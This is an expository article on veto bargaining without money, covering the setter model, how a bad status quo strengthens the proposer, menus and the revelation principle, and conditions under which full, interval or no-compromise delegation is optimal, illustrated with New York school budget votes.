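# How to make proposals to a veto player whose preferences are uncertain: menus, single-peaked preferences and bargaining without money

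## What can a proposer get when the veto player's preferences are known?

In veto bargaining, one party, the proposer ("he"), decides what to offer, and the other, the veto player ("she"), can only accept or refuse. If she refuses, the existing state of affairs, called the status quo, continues. Many political decisions have this form. Cameron and McCarty's (2004) survey of the field, *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, lists among others treaties that a legislature may reject but not amend and regulations that a court may strike down.

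The best-studied proposer and veto player are the US Congress and the president. Congress passes a bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and after a veto the old law stands unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override. School boards in several US states have a similar relationship with their voters. In May 2026 the board in Lyndonville, a small district in New York State, asked voters to approve a budget of $19,194,000, with a tax increase of 2.5%. They rejected it by 172 votes to 129. The board proposed the same budget again in June, and voters rejected it by 327 to 292, according to Rivers (2026), in *Lyndonville’s school budget voted down second time, forcing contingency budget*. New York's education law, as published by the New York State Senate, allows no third vote, so the district had to adopt a contingency budget with no tax increase and $266,495 of cuts.

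The Lyndonville board would presumably have preferred a smaller budget that passed to a larger one that failed, but it did not know how small the budget had to be. A proposer in this position needs the consent of someone whose preferences he does not know, and he cannot pay her to agree. He could make a single offer, or he could give her a menu, a set of options from which she picks one or none. A menu usually serves him better, but it is harder to say which menu is best. It helps to begin with the easier problem in which he knows exactly what she wants, because no menu can get him more than he would get with that knowledge.

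### The model of 1978

The model comes from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, who were studying referendums on local spending. The standard theory of the time held that majority voting leads to the budget preferred by the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by the budget they want. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, objected that this result needs competing proposals. When a single "setter", such as a school superintendent, controls what goes on the ballot, voters can only accept or reject the budget on offer. Rosenthal later conceded that this "setter model" puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. But Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, still list it among the bargaining problems that their more general model covers.

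In the form that later work uses, outcomes are points on a line. The line might measure the size of a budget or the strictness of a law. The status quo sits at 0. Each player has an ideal point, the outcome that he or she likes best: the proposer's is 1 and the veto player's is v. The proposer makes one offer. If the veto player accepts, the offer becomes the outcome; if she refuses, the outcome is 0, and either way the game ends. (Romer and Rosenthal's setter had no ideal point and simply wanted as much spending as possible. They showed that little changes if he has one, since a setter who could pass a budget above his ideal could also pass the ideal itself.)

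Both players have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has an ideal outcome and likes outcomes less and less as they move away from it in either direction. Not all preferences are like this. A parent might like a very well-funded public school best, a very cheap one second best and a moderately funded one least, because with the cheap one she would pay for a private school and at least save on tax. Romer and Rosenthal therefore expected single-peaked preferences over school budgets mainly where there are few private alternatives.

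Most later models add symmetry, meaning that the curve falls equally fast on both sides, so only the distance from the ideal point matters. If v is positive, the status quo lies at distance v to the left of the veto player's ideal point, and 2v lies at the same distance to the right. She therefore prefers any outcome between 0 and 2v to the status quo and refuses anything beyond 2v. With v = 0.3, for example, she accepts 0.5, which is 0.2 from her ideal, and refuses 0.7, which is 0.4 from it. At exactly 0.6 she is indifferent, and the usual convention is that she accepts. This convention matters little, since the proposer could always offer slightly less.

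His best offer follows at once. He wants the outcome nearest to 1 among those she will accept.

- If v is 1/2 or more, then 2v is at least 1, so he offers 1 and gets his ideal outcome.
- If v lies between 0 and 1/2, he offers 2v, the most she will tolerate.
- If v is negative, she wants to move away from him. No change that he likes will pass, and the status quo stays.

The veto player never uses her veto, because a proposer who knows v never makes an offer that she would refuse. The veto still affects the outcome, which is 0.6 when v = 0.3 but would be 1 without a veto. As Cameron and McCarty point out, one therefore cannot judge the strength of a veto from how often its holder uses it. For example, New York voters approved 645 school budgets in spring 2026 and rejected 29, according to *95.7 Percent Passage Rate for School Budgets 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from the teachers' union NYSUT.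 Those figures are equally compatible with powerless voters and with powerful voters whose boards had trimmed the budgets beforehand.

An electorate with symmetric preferences can be treated as a single veto player, because a majority accepts an offer exactly when the median voter does. A stricter voting rule makes a more reluctant voter decisive. Of the 29 New York districts whose budgets were defeated, 14 needed 60% approval because they wanted to exceed a limit on local taxes, and six of those 14 budgets won a simple majority. The option to override a presidential veto, by contrast, makes passage easier, because Congress has to satisfy only the president or the legislator whose vote completes the two-thirds majority, whichever is easier to please.

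### Why a bad status quo helps the proposer

If the status quo is some other point q below v, the same symmetry argument makes 2v − q the highest offer the veto player accepts. Each unit the status quo moves further below her ideal raises the outcome the proposer can get by one unit, until he reaches his own ideal of 1. With v = 0.4, he can get 0.6 when the status quo is 0.2, 0.8 when it is 0, and 1 when it is −0.2. If the status quo is anywhere from her ideal point to his, he cannot improve on it, because any change that helps one of them hurts the other.

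Romer and Rosenthal proved the main part of this without assuming symmetry. Suppose a voter prefers a proposed budget to a smaller status quo, and the status quo is then lowered. With single-peaked preferences, a middle point can't be worse than the points on both sides of it. The original status quo lies between the lower one and the proposal, and it is worse than the proposal, so it must be better than the lower one. The voter therefore prefers the proposal to the lower status quo too. This means that lowering the status quo never loses the setter a vote, and the largest budget he can pass never falls. The result applies when the status quo is below the median voter's ideal budget, because above that point no larger budget can win a majority.

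One of their illustrations is a highway department that wants voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that will pass, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the right size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They were also wary of "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have required federal programmes to justify all their spending from zero every five years. If an agency controls the proposal and most legislators would hate to see its programme disappear, a status quo of zero strengthens the agency.

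Oregon's school districts offered something close to a test of the prediction that a higher status quo weakens the setter. State law set each district's status quo by a formula that started from its 1916 tax base, which left many districts with a status quo of zero. The state changed the rule in 1987, and Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the prediction held up. At the other extreme, Lyndonville's voters faced cuts worth about 1.4% of the budget if they said no, which is not much of a threat.

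### A worked example

The simplest measure of how well a player does is linear loss, the distance between the outcome and the player's ideal point. Quadratic loss is the square of that distance. The choice between them matters when the outcome is random. Suppose the proposer's ideal point is 1, and compare a certain outcome of 1/2 with a coin toss between 0 and 1. Under linear loss, his expected loss is 1/2 in both cases. Under quadratic loss, it is 1/4 for the certain outcome and 1/2 for the coin toss. Quadratic loss makes him averse to risk because squaring gives large misses more than proportional weight.

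Suppose v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the proposer learns v before he makes his offer. With quadratic loss, four possible veto players fare as follows.

| Her ideal point v | Highest offer she accepts | His offer | His loss | Her loss | Her loss after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
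| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The proposer loses nothing when v is above 1/2. When v is below 1/2, he offers 2v and loses (1 − 2v)². These offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average squared distance from 1 is 1/3. Since v is below 1/2 half the time, the expected loss is 1/6.

The veto player's loss is v² when v is below 1/2, since the offer 2v lies at distance v from her ideal, and (1 − v)² when v is above 1/2. Each half contributes 1/24, so her expected loss is 1/12. Under the status quo, the proposer would have lost 1 and she would have lost 1/3 on average. Both gain from the bargain, but she gains only when v is above 1/2, and below that she is no better off than after a veto. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2019), in slides for *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, say that when preferences are known the proposer "extracts all surplus". That is true of veto players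 with v below 1/2, but one with v = 0.8 does very well, because the proposer already has his ideal outcome and no reason to push further.

### When the proposer does not know v

The model predicts no vetoes, but vetoes happen. The usual fix is to drop the assumption that the proposer knows v. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) took a step in this direction with a setter who is unsure who will vote. In Lyndonville, for example, turnout rose from 301 to 619 between the two ballots. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021), v is the veto player's private information, called her type. A type distribution F describes the proposer's beliefs about v, where F(x) is the probability that v is at most x. The density f measures how concentrated the probability is around each point. In the uniform example, F(x) = x and f = 1 between 0 and 1.

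The veto player has good reason to keep v to herself, so asking her what she wants is not enough. If the proposer knows that v = 0.4, he offers 0.8, which is no better for her than a veto. If he mistakenly believed that v = 0.2, he would offer 0.4, her ideal outcome. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies the same situation with a veto player who can choose what to reveal, and there too she gets her lowest possible payoff when the proposer knows v exactly.

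When the proposer makes a single offer a, types below a/2 veto it, which happens with probability F(a/2). Types above a/2 accept it, but nearly all of them would have accepted more, unless a is already 1. In the uniform example, the lowest quarter of types veto an offer of 0.5, while a type of 0.4 accepts it but would have agreed to 0.8. A higher offer gets more from the types who accept it, but more types veto it. A third of all types veto even the best single offer in this example, 2/3.

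In an example from Cameron and McCarty, the veto player's ideal point is either 1/4 or 0.6. Both types accept an offer of 1/2. The proposer prefers 1, but the type at 1/4 refuses it. Under linear loss, the proposer loses 1/2 if he offers 1/2, and loses 1 if he offers 1 and is refused, so he should offer 1 if the probability of the type at 1/4 is below 1/2. Under quadratic loss, he loses only 1/4 by offering 1/2, so he should offer 1 only if that probability is below 1/4. In either case, he does worse on average than if he knew the veto player's type.

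### Why he cannot simply pay her

With money, he could improve on such offers. Suppose he knows that v = 1/4, so his best offer is 1/2, and each player values a unit of quadratic loss at one unit of money. Moving the outcome from 1/2 to 0.625 would hurt her by about 0.08 and help him by about 0.11. He could pay her 0.09 to agree, and both would be better off. Money would also help when he does not know v, because he could attach different payments to different outcomes and learn her type from her choice, much as an airline sorts passengers by offering different tickets at different prices.

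"Without transfers" rules out all of this. The players make no payments to each other, and no side deal on another matter replaces one. This assumption is mostly realistic in the settings the theory covers. A legislature that paid a president to sign a bill would be committing bribery, and so would a prosecutor who paid a jury to convict. Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, trace the constraint to ethics and institutions. For example, societies make many political decisions without payments, and patients who need a kidney may arrange exchanges through their relatives although the law forbids them to buy one. The proposer is left with the list of outcomes from which she may choose.

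## How can a menu draw out private preferences without money?

A proposer who does not know a veto player's ideal point can do more than make a single offer. He could start low and raise his offer after a refusal, ask her what she wants and promise to take the answer into account, or leave the matter to a mediator. There are infinitely many such procedures, so nobody could compare them one by one. Kartik and colleagues instead look for the best result the proposer could get from any of them, using mechanism design, the part of economics that treats the rules of a game as something to choose.

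### Every procedure without lotteries is a menu

Leonid Hurwicz, who founded mechanism design, defined a mechanism as a system in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In veto bargaining, a message could be a yes or a no, a speech or a number. In the simplest kind, a direct mechanism, the veto player reports her type, truthfully or not, and the rule assigns an outcome to each report. The mechanism is incentive compatible if she never gains from a false report, meaning that each type likes the outcome meant for her at least as well as the one meant for any other type.

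The proposer loses nothing by considering only direct mechanisms. According to the revelation principle, an incentive-compatible direct mechanism can reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure, meaning any pattern of behaviour in which nobody could gain by acting differently alone. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) gives a short proof. Suppose that in some procedure type t does best by sending the message m(t). A direct mechanism can then give a report of t the same outcome that m(t) led to. If type t could gain by reporting another type, she could also have gained in the original procedure by sending that type's message, which contradicts the assumption that m(t) was her best choice.

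Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains the same proof with a mediator. Each person tells the mediator the truth, and he then does what she would have done in the original game, including any lying. If she could gain by lying to him, she could also have gained by changing her strategy in the original game, but that strategy was already her best.

The veto also adds a participation constraint, which requires each type to like the outcome meant for her at least as well as the status quo.

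If the rule assigns a definite outcome to each report, rather than a lottery, the veto player can instead choose directly from a menu of all these outcomes. Incentive compatibility ensures that she likes nothing on the menu better than the outcome meant for her, and the participation constraint ensures that she does not prefer a veto. The menu therefore leads to the same result as the mechanism and the procedure behind it.

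The argument also works in the other direction. Take any menu, and assign to each type whatever she likes best among its options and the status quo. She has no reason to misreport, because her report cannot change the set and only serves to find her favourite in it. (The menu does have to include its endpoints. If it held every outcome strictly above 0.4, a type at 0.3 would have no best choice, since she could always find something slightly closer to 0.4.)

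Suppose the proposer binds himself to offer 0.4 first, then 1 if she refuses, and then nothing more. If neither of them minds waiting, she is in effect choosing from the menu {0.4, 1}. Thus no procedure without lotteries can give the proposer more than the best menu does. Lotteries sometimes give him more, but under fairly broad conditions they do not.

Economists in the West and control theorists in Moscow separately found this link between truthful reports and menus. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the Moscow version to V. N. Burkov, who studied how a planner should deal with better-informed subordinates. In 1969 Burkov proposed giving each subordinate the plan that is best for him according to the preferences he reports, so that he has no reason to distort them. In 1985 Burkov and Enaleev proved that telling the truth is always best for a subordinate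 exactly when he receives his favourite from a set that his own report cannot change. Western economists call this the taxation principle. A published tax schedule works in the same way, since taxpayers choose how much to earn without having to declare how able they are.

### Why she needs someone else's menu

A veto player may know what she wants and still be unable to choose it or make the proposer put every option on the menu. The reason varies. A voter, for example, could write down a school budget figure as easily as the board can, but she has no right to put it on the ballot. Kartik and colleagues take such rules as given, so their theory does not explain why anyone would agree to them.

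In other cases the proposer does work that the veto player cannot or will not do. A manager may know exactly what sort of candidate she wants but have no time to search, so she depends on a committee to find some. A salesperson can keep a product in the back room and tell the customer that it is out of stock. A president cannot sign a policy that nobody has drafted. Ali and colleagues, in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, add the possibility that some policies are not viable and that the veto player cannot evaluate them.

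A party with the power to decide may want to let the other side propose and keep only a veto. Mylovanov (2004) considers a principal who knows less than her agent and cannot use money. She can get any incentive-compatible outcome this way by choosing in advance what will happen if she vetoes.

Sometimes the veto player has a few options of her own, like a manager who already knows two suitable candidates. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) covers delegation problems of this sort, in which a default menu replaces the single status quo. The participation constraint is then stricter, because each type must do at least as well as she would with her favourite item on that menu.

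### Why different types choose differently

A menu helps the proposer only if different types pick different options from it. A list of prices for the same item does not separate types in this way. If a seller offers an item at a price of 8 or 15, a buyer who values it at 10 and a buyer who values it at 20 will both pay 8, so the seller gains nothing by also listing 15.

The same kind of list works with single-peaked preferences. If the menu is {0.4, 1}, a veto player with ideal point v = 0.3 takes 0.4. One with v = 0.8 takes 1 because it is 0.2 from her ideal point, while 0.4 is twice as far away.

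*From Design to Disclosure* treats both selling and veto bargaining. A buyer accepts any price up to her value, and a veto player accepts any outcome up to 2v. But the buyer always prefers a lower price, whereas the veto player can find an outcome too low. The proposer can therefore offer low types an option that high types won't choose. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) point to this as the main difference between the two settings.

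With symmetric preferences, the veto player picks the option nearest to v, so the midpoint between two neighbouring options separates the types who choose one from those who choose the other. If the menu is {a, 1}, with 0 < a < 1, she chooses among 0, a and 1, because she can always veto. Types below a/2 veto, types from a/2 to (1 + a)/2 take a, and higher types take 1. When a = 0.4, the dividing points are 0.2 and 0.7.

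An interval menu [c, 1] has no gaps above the threshold c, so the only relevant midpoint is the one between the status quo and c.

| Her ideal point v | What she picks from [c, 1] | Example with c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| below c/2 | nothing; she vetoes | v = 0.1 gets 0 |
| from c/2 to c | c | v = 0.3 gets 0.4 |
| from c to 1 | her ideal point v | v = 0.8 gets 0.8 |
| above 1 | 1 | v = 1.2 gets 1 |

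To get different types to choose different options, the proposer may have to accept a much worse outcome from one of them. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner show this with two types, whose ideal points we can place at 0.4 and 0.6. If the proposer knew which type he faced, he would get 0.8 from the lower type and 1 from the higher one. But if he puts both 0.8 and 1 on a menu, the higher type takes 0.8, which is closer to her ideal point. She will choose 1, which is 0.4 from her ideal point, only if the other option is at least as far away, so he has to lower that option from 0.8 to 0.2.

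He can therefore offer the menu {0.2, 1}, from which the lower type picks 0.2 and the higher type picks 1, or offer only 0.8, which both types accept. Under linear loss, his loss from the menu is 0.8 if she is the lower type and zero if she is the higher type, while his loss from the single offer is always 0.2. The menu is better for him only if the probability of the higher type is above 3/4.

### The conditions in algebra

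With quadratic loss, type v's utility from an outcome a is −(v − a)², which equals −v² + 2av − a². The term −v² is the same for every outcome, so it cannot affect her choice. Without it, and with the rest halved, her utility becomes

av − a²/2.

On this scale the status quo is worth 0, and a positive outcome is worth more than 0 exactly when it is below 2v. The formula resembles the utility of a buyer who gets a units, each worth v to her, and pays a²/2 for them. A seller could change that payment, but the proposer cannot change a²/2 because it is part of the veto player's preferences.

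Write α(v) for the outcome that type v gets. Incentive compatibility restricts α in two ways. The simpler restriction is monotonicity. Take two types, v and a higher one w. Neither may prefer the other's outcome:

vα(v) − α(v)²/2 ≥ vα(w) − α(w)²/2

wα(w) − α(w)²/2 ≥ wα(v) − α(v)²/2

Adding the two lines cancels the squares and gives (w − v)(α(w) − α(v)) ≥ 0, so a higher type never gets a lower outcome.

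Making offers rise with v is not enough to make the veto player report v truthfully. The offers the proposer would make if he knew v also rise with v, but if he promised to base them on her report, a veto player with v = 0.4 would claim that v = 0.2.

To exclude such cases we need to look at how well each type does. Let V(v) be type v's utility from the outcome she gets. If we plot av − a²/2 against v, each option a becomes a straight line with slope a. She picks the option whose line is highest at her v, so V follows the highest of these lines, and its slope at v is α(v). Type 0 has to get the status quo, because she likes every other outcome less, so V(0) = 0. Adding up the slopes from 0 to v gives the envelope condition:

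vα(v) − α(v)²/2 = ∫₀ᵛ α(s) ds.

We can check this with the menu {0.4, 1} and a type at 0.8, who picks 1. The left side is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. On the right side, α is 0 up to 0.2, 0.4 from there to 0.7, and 1 after that, so the area under it up to 0.8 is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. With the offers 2v, the left side for a type at 0.4 is 0 and the right side is 0.16, so the condition fails.

Monotonicity and the envelope condition are also sufficient to ensure that no type gains by pretending to be another. The outcome of a higher type w is worth V(w) − (w − v)α(w) to type v. Between v and w, V rises by the area under α, which is at most (w − v)α(w) because monotonicity keeps α at or below α(w) there. So type v gets at most V(v) by pretending to be w. The argument for pretending to be a lower type is the same with the signs reversed. The participation constraint then holds for everyone, because any type could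 pretend to be type 0 and get the status quo.

Under these conditions, the proposer can only choose which outcomes to leave off the menu. He cannot, for instance, give every type slightly more than she wants. Wherever α changes smoothly, differentiating the envelope condition gives α′(v)(v − α(v)) = 0, so over any such stretch either all types get the same outcome or each gets her ideal point. Where α jumps, V is continuous, so the type at the jump is indifferent between the two outcomes and lies at their midpoint.

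### What changes with other preferences, lotteries and later vetoes

Quadratic loss made the algebra easier, but the veto player's choices do not depend on it. With linear loss she would pick the same option from any menu, because she would still rank outcomes by their distance from v. Kartik and colleagues note in their slides that many of their results would hold for any symmetric loss function.

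Two veto players who agree about every definite outcome can still disagree about a lottery, because quadratic loss makes a veto player averse to risk and linear loss does not. Suppose v = 1 and she can choose between 0.5 for certain and a lottery that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. She takes the lottery under linear loss and the certain outcome under quadratic loss.

Symmetry matters even without lotteries, because it means that she accepts proposals up to 2v and that the dividing point between types who choose adjacent options is the midpoint of those options. If she minded too much change far more than too little, a type with ideal point 0.3 might refuse 0.5, even though the status quo is further from her ideal point.

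This problem arises only where the menu has gaps. From the full menu [0, 1], any type between 0 and 1 takes her ideal point, whatever the shape of her preferences on either side of it. Novikov reports a more general result. Under a rule where nobody can gain by misreporting single-peaked preferences, the outcome depends on ideal points alone if and only if the possible outcomes form an interval. Hervé Moulin showed that such a rule, if it uses only ideal points and treats everyone alike, picks the median of the voters' ideal points and some fixed numbers, called "phantom voters". The menu [0, 1] is the simplest example, with one real voter at v and phantom voters at 0 and 1.

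So far, the veto player has decided once, when she sees the menu. Compte and Jehiel (2009), in *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, study a stronger right, which lets a party secure at least her outside option "in any event", even after the mechanism has settled on an outcome. *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design*, also by Compte and Jehiel, notes that most labour contracts allow an employee to leave after she has signed. A senate that confirms a judge for life, however, has no later chance to refuse.

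The stronger right changes nothing when the menu contains only definite outcomes, because the veto player knows what she will get and would not pick something she would later veto. It matters when the menu includes lotteries, because she can reject a bad draw. This also makes it more tempting to pretend to be another type, since she can veto draws that the other type would have accepted.

Suppose loss is quadratic and the menu offers either a certain outcome of 0.36 or a lottery that gives 0.2 or 1 with equal probability. A type at 1 prefers the lottery and would accept either of its results. A type at 0.2 loses about 0.026 with the certain outcome and 0.32 with the lottery, so she chooses the certain outcome. If she can veto after the draw, however, she chooses the lottery, accepts 0.2 and vetoes 1. This lowers her expected loss to 0.02, so both types now choose the lottery.

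Kartik and colleagues assume only the weaker veto right, but their conclusions about menus also hold under the stronger one. The stronger right rules out some lotteries but doesn't affect menus of definite outcomes, so any such menu that was better than every lottery under the weaker right is still better under the stronger one.

### What belongs on the menu

Kartik and colleagues state a lemma that some optimal menu contains the proposer's ideal outcome, 1, and lies within [0, 1]. The proposer can therefore limit his search to menus of this kind.

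Adding 1 to a menu cannot hurt the proposer, because each type either ignores it or switches to it, and no outcome is better for him. Removing everything above 1 from a menu that contains 1 affects only types who chose a higher outcome. Their ideal points must be above 1, so they like 1 best among the remaining options, and he gains when they switch to it. Removing everything below 0 affects only types who chose a negative outcome over the status quo. Their ideal points are below 0, so they now veto, and the proposer prefers 0 to any negative outcome. The proof assumes single-peaked preferences but not symmetric ones.

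A similar argument shows why a single offer between 0 and 1 is never the proposer's best choice. If he replaces the offer a with the interval [a, 1], types below a/2 still refuse and types between a/2 and a still take a. But types above a now choose something higher than a, which both players prefer.

In the uniform example with quadratic loss, the best single offer, 2/3, gives the proposer an average loss of 0.407. The menu [2/3, 1] reduces this to 0.383. The gain is small because the lowest third of types veto both the single offer and the menu, and the proposer can win any of them over only by offering something below 2/3.

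However, adding a lower option also draws some types away from a higher one. Suppose the menu contains only 1, and the proposer considers adding 0.4. Types between 0.2 and 0.5, who would have vetoed 1, would now accept 0.4. But types between 0.5 and 0.7, who would have accepted 1, would also switch to 0.4.

In the uniform example with linear loss, the two effects cancel. He gains 0.4 with probability 0.3 and loses 0.6 with probability 0.2, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.12. The same is true for any option m added between two neighbouring options l and h, where the expected gain and loss both equal (h − m)(m − l)/2.

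The gain and loss from adding 0.4 change if the proposer is risk-averse or the types are not spread evenly. With quadratic loss, avoiding a veto matters more to him, and adding 0.4 gains him 0.192 and loses him 0.072. With linear loss, he should add 0.4 only if a type between 0.2 and 0.5 is more than one and a half times as likely as a type between 0.5 and 0.7.

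## Which menu is best for the proposer?

A menu that contains 1 and nothing outside [0, 1] serves the proposer at least as well as any other, so he only has to decide which outcomes between 0 and 1 to leave off. Kartik and colleagues answer this question in the published version of their paper (*American Economic Review*, 2021), concentrating on three simple kinds of menu. Under full delegation, the proposer offers every outcome from the status quo to his own ideal, [0, 1]. Under no compromise, he offers only 1. Under interval delegation, he offers everything from a threshold c to 1, so full delegation is the case c = 0 and no compromise is the case c = 1.

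The best menu depends on how likely each type is and on how much the proposer dislikes risk. Only types between 0 and 1 matter, because negative types always veto and types above 1 always take 1.

### Cutting a gap out of the menu

Every type between 0 and 1 takes her ideal point from the full menu. Any other menu within [0, 1] is the full menu with one or more gaps cut out. For example, [c, 1] has a gap from 0 to c, because the veto player can always have 0.

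If the proposer removes every outcome strictly between l and h from the menu, types in the lower half of the gap drop to l, which hurts him, and types in the upper half rise to h, which helps him. For example, if the gap runs from 0.2 to 0.6, a type at 0.3 drops to 0.2 and a type at 0.5 rises to 0.6.

We can pair each type in the gap whose outcome drops by x with the type x below the gap's upper end, whose outcome rises by x. If the density falls across the gap, the type whose outcome drops is always the more likely of the two, so the average outcome gets worse for the proposer. The outcomes also become more spread out. A risk-averse or risk-neutral proposer therefore does better to keep the options in the gap on the menu, so full delegation is the best menu whenever the density is decreasing on [0, 1].

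If the density rises across the gap, cutting it improves the average outcome but still adds risk. Write u(a) for the proposer's utility from outcome a, which is just his loss with a minus sign, u′ for its slope and u″ for its curvature. Removing a narrow gap of width w around v changes his expected utility by approximately

(w³/24) × [u′(v)f′(v) + 2u″(v)f(v)].

The first term in the brackets is the effect on the average, which is a gain if the density is rising. The second is the effect of the extra spread, which is zero under linear loss (u″ = 0) and negative under quadratic loss (u″ = −2).

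### When he should offer everything

Kartik and colleagues measure the curvature of the proposer's utility by κ, the smallest value that −u″ takes between 0 and 1. Under linear loss κ is 0, and under quadratic loss it is 2. If his loss is a mixture, with weight γ on quadratic loss and 1 − γ on linear loss, then κ = 2γ. Their first proposition is that full delegation is best if

κF(v) − u′(v)f(v) is increasing on [0, 1],

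where "increasing" allows flat stretches. For these three kinds of loss −u″ equals κ everywhere, so the slope of this expression is 2κf(v) − u′(v)f′(v). That is the expression in brackets above with its sign reversed. The condition therefore holds exactly when no narrow gap is worth cutting, and Kartik and colleagues show that no wider gap is worth cutting either. For these losses the condition is also necessary. For other concave utilities, where the curvature varies, it is only sufficient.

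The proposition has two corollaries. The first is that full delegation is best if the density is decreasing. This includes any distribution with a single peak below 0, where the proposer thinks that the veto player most likely wants to move away from him. The second is that full delegation is best for any type distribution if the proposer is sufficiently averse to risk. The proof of the second corollary, in the *Online Appendices for Delegation in Veto Bargaining* by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), compares −u″/u′, a standard measure of risk aversion, with f′/f, the proportional rate at which the density grows. The proposition's condition holds if −u″/u′ is everywhere at least as large as the highest value of f′/f.

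Part of this result was already known for quadratic loss. In 2008, Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek studied how much choice a manager should leave to a better-informed subordinate, in a setting without a veto. Kartik and colleagues note that the condition for full delegation among menus of definite outcomes follows from that work. Their proposition also covers other concave utilities and shows that no menu with lotteries does better.

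In the uniform example with quadratic loss, the expression is 2v − 2(1 − v) = 4v − 2, which is increasing, so full delegation is best. Here a gap of width w costs the proposer exactly w³/6, wherever he cuts it. An interval menu [c, 1] has a gap of width c, so his expected loss is

1/3 + c³/6.

The proposer's expected loss is 1/3 under full delegation and 1/2 under no compromise. The veto player loses nothing under full delegation, because she always gets her ideal point, v. If the proposer had known v, his expected loss would have been only 1/6 and hers would have been 1/12.

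A proposer who controls the menu and can commit to it may still do best to let the veto player choose almost freely, excluding only outcomes below the status quo or beyond the proposer's ideal. This is because any menu that makes some types choose higher outcomes will make others choose lower ones.

Full delegation also leaves no mutually beneficial agreement unmade. If v is between 0 and 1, the veto player gets her favourite outcome, so any change would hurt her. If v is above 1, the proposer gets his favourite outcome. If v is negative, the outcome is 0, and she would prefer something lower while he would prefer something higher. In most bargaining problems with private information, by contrast, the informed party can gain from that information only if some beneficial deals are missed. For example, a shop that sets one price for everyone turns away some customers who would have paid more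 than the item cost the shop.

Interval delegation with a positive threshold c misses some agreements. Types between 0 and c/2 veto, although both players would prefer any outcome slightly above the status quo. Types between c/2 and c get c, which is more than they want, but no change from c would help both players.

Full delegation is never best if the proposer can rule out types near 0. If the lowest possible type is 0.2, for example, every type accepts 0.4, so he can offer [0.4, 1] without risking a veto. He would do strictly worse with [0.2, 1], because types between 0.2 and 0.4 would choose their ideal points instead of 0.4.

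### When he should offer only his ideal

Under linear loss, the proposer cares only about the average outcome. If the density is increasing on [0, 1], removing any interval of options between 0 and 1 improves that average, so he should remove everything between them. Kartik and colleagues illustrate this with a salesperson who chooses which products to show a customer. If the commission rises in proportion to quality, the salesperson should show only the best product when customers who want higher quality are more common than those who want less, and every product when they are less common.

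The density does not have to increase throughout. If the proposer adds an option m to a menu that contains only 1, types from m/2 to 1/2 accept m instead of vetoing, but types from 1/2 to (1 + m)/2 switch from 1 to m. These effects cancel when the types are evenly spread, so the option helps him only if the average density is higher from m/2 to 1/2 than from 1/2 to (1 + m)/2.

Write D(x, y) for the average density between x and y, which is (F(y) − F(x))/(y − x). For linear loss, quadratic loss and mixtures of the two, the second proposition is that no compromise is best if and only if

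u′(t) × D(1/2, t) ≥ u′(s) × D(s, 1/2) for all s below 1/2 and all t above it, up to 1.

Under linear loss, u′ is 1 everywhere, so the condition depends only on the average densities. No compromise is then best if the graph of F between 0 and 1 never goes below its tangent line at v = 1/2. An increasing density guarantees this, but the density may also fall in places, as long as they are far enough from 1/2.

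Adding a single option m to the menu tests the condition only at s = m/2 and t = (1 + m)/2. The condition also covers other pairs of s and t because the proposer might offer lotteries, which can attract a narrower group of types. When the condition fails, no compromise may still be the best menu of definite outcomes, but some menu with a lottery beats it.

Offering only 1 (no compromise) is never best if the proposer's utility is flat at his ideal point, as it is under quadratic loss. An outcome slightly below 1 is then almost as good for him, and offering one noticeably reduces the risk of a veto. In the uniform example, suppose he replaces the offer of 1 with the menu [0.9, 1]. Types between 0.45 and 0.5, who would have vetoed 1, now accept 0.9. They have probability 0.05, and his loss from them falls from 1 to 0.01, which raises his expected utility by about 0.05. Types above 1/2 now choose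 outcomes between 0.9 and 1, which lowers it by only about 0.004. In the condition above, u′(1) = 0 makes the left side zero at t = 1, while the right side is positive.

### Where to set the threshold

Between the two extremes, the proposer sets a threshold c. Since types below c/2 veto and types from c/2 to c take c, his expected utility is

W(c) = F(c/2)u(0) + [F(c) − F(c/2)]u(c) + ∫꜀¹ f(v)u(v)dv + [1 − F(1)]u(1).

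If he raises c slightly, he gets a little more from every type between c/2 and c. But the types just above c/2 now veto, and he drops from u(c) to u(0) with each of them. Types above c choose their ideal points as before. At the best threshold inside (0, 1), the gain and the loss balance:

2u′(c)[F(c) − F(c/2)] = f(c/2)[u(c) − u(0)].

The 2 appears because raising c by some amount moves the dividing point c/2 by only half as much.

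This equation finds the best interval at most. It does not show that an interval is better than other menus, since the proposer might gain by cutting more gaps above c or by adding options below it. The third proposition of Kartik and colleagues deals with both possibilities. For linear loss, quadratic loss and mixtures, a menu [c, 1] with c strictly between 0 and 1 is best if and only if three conditions hold:

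- (i) κF(v) − u′(v)f(v) is increasing on [c, 1];
- (ii) u′(t) × D(c/2, t) ≥ u′(c) × D(c/2, c) for every t between c/2 and c;
- (iii) u′(c) × D(c/2, c) ≥ u′(s) × D(s, c/2) for every s from 0 to c/2.

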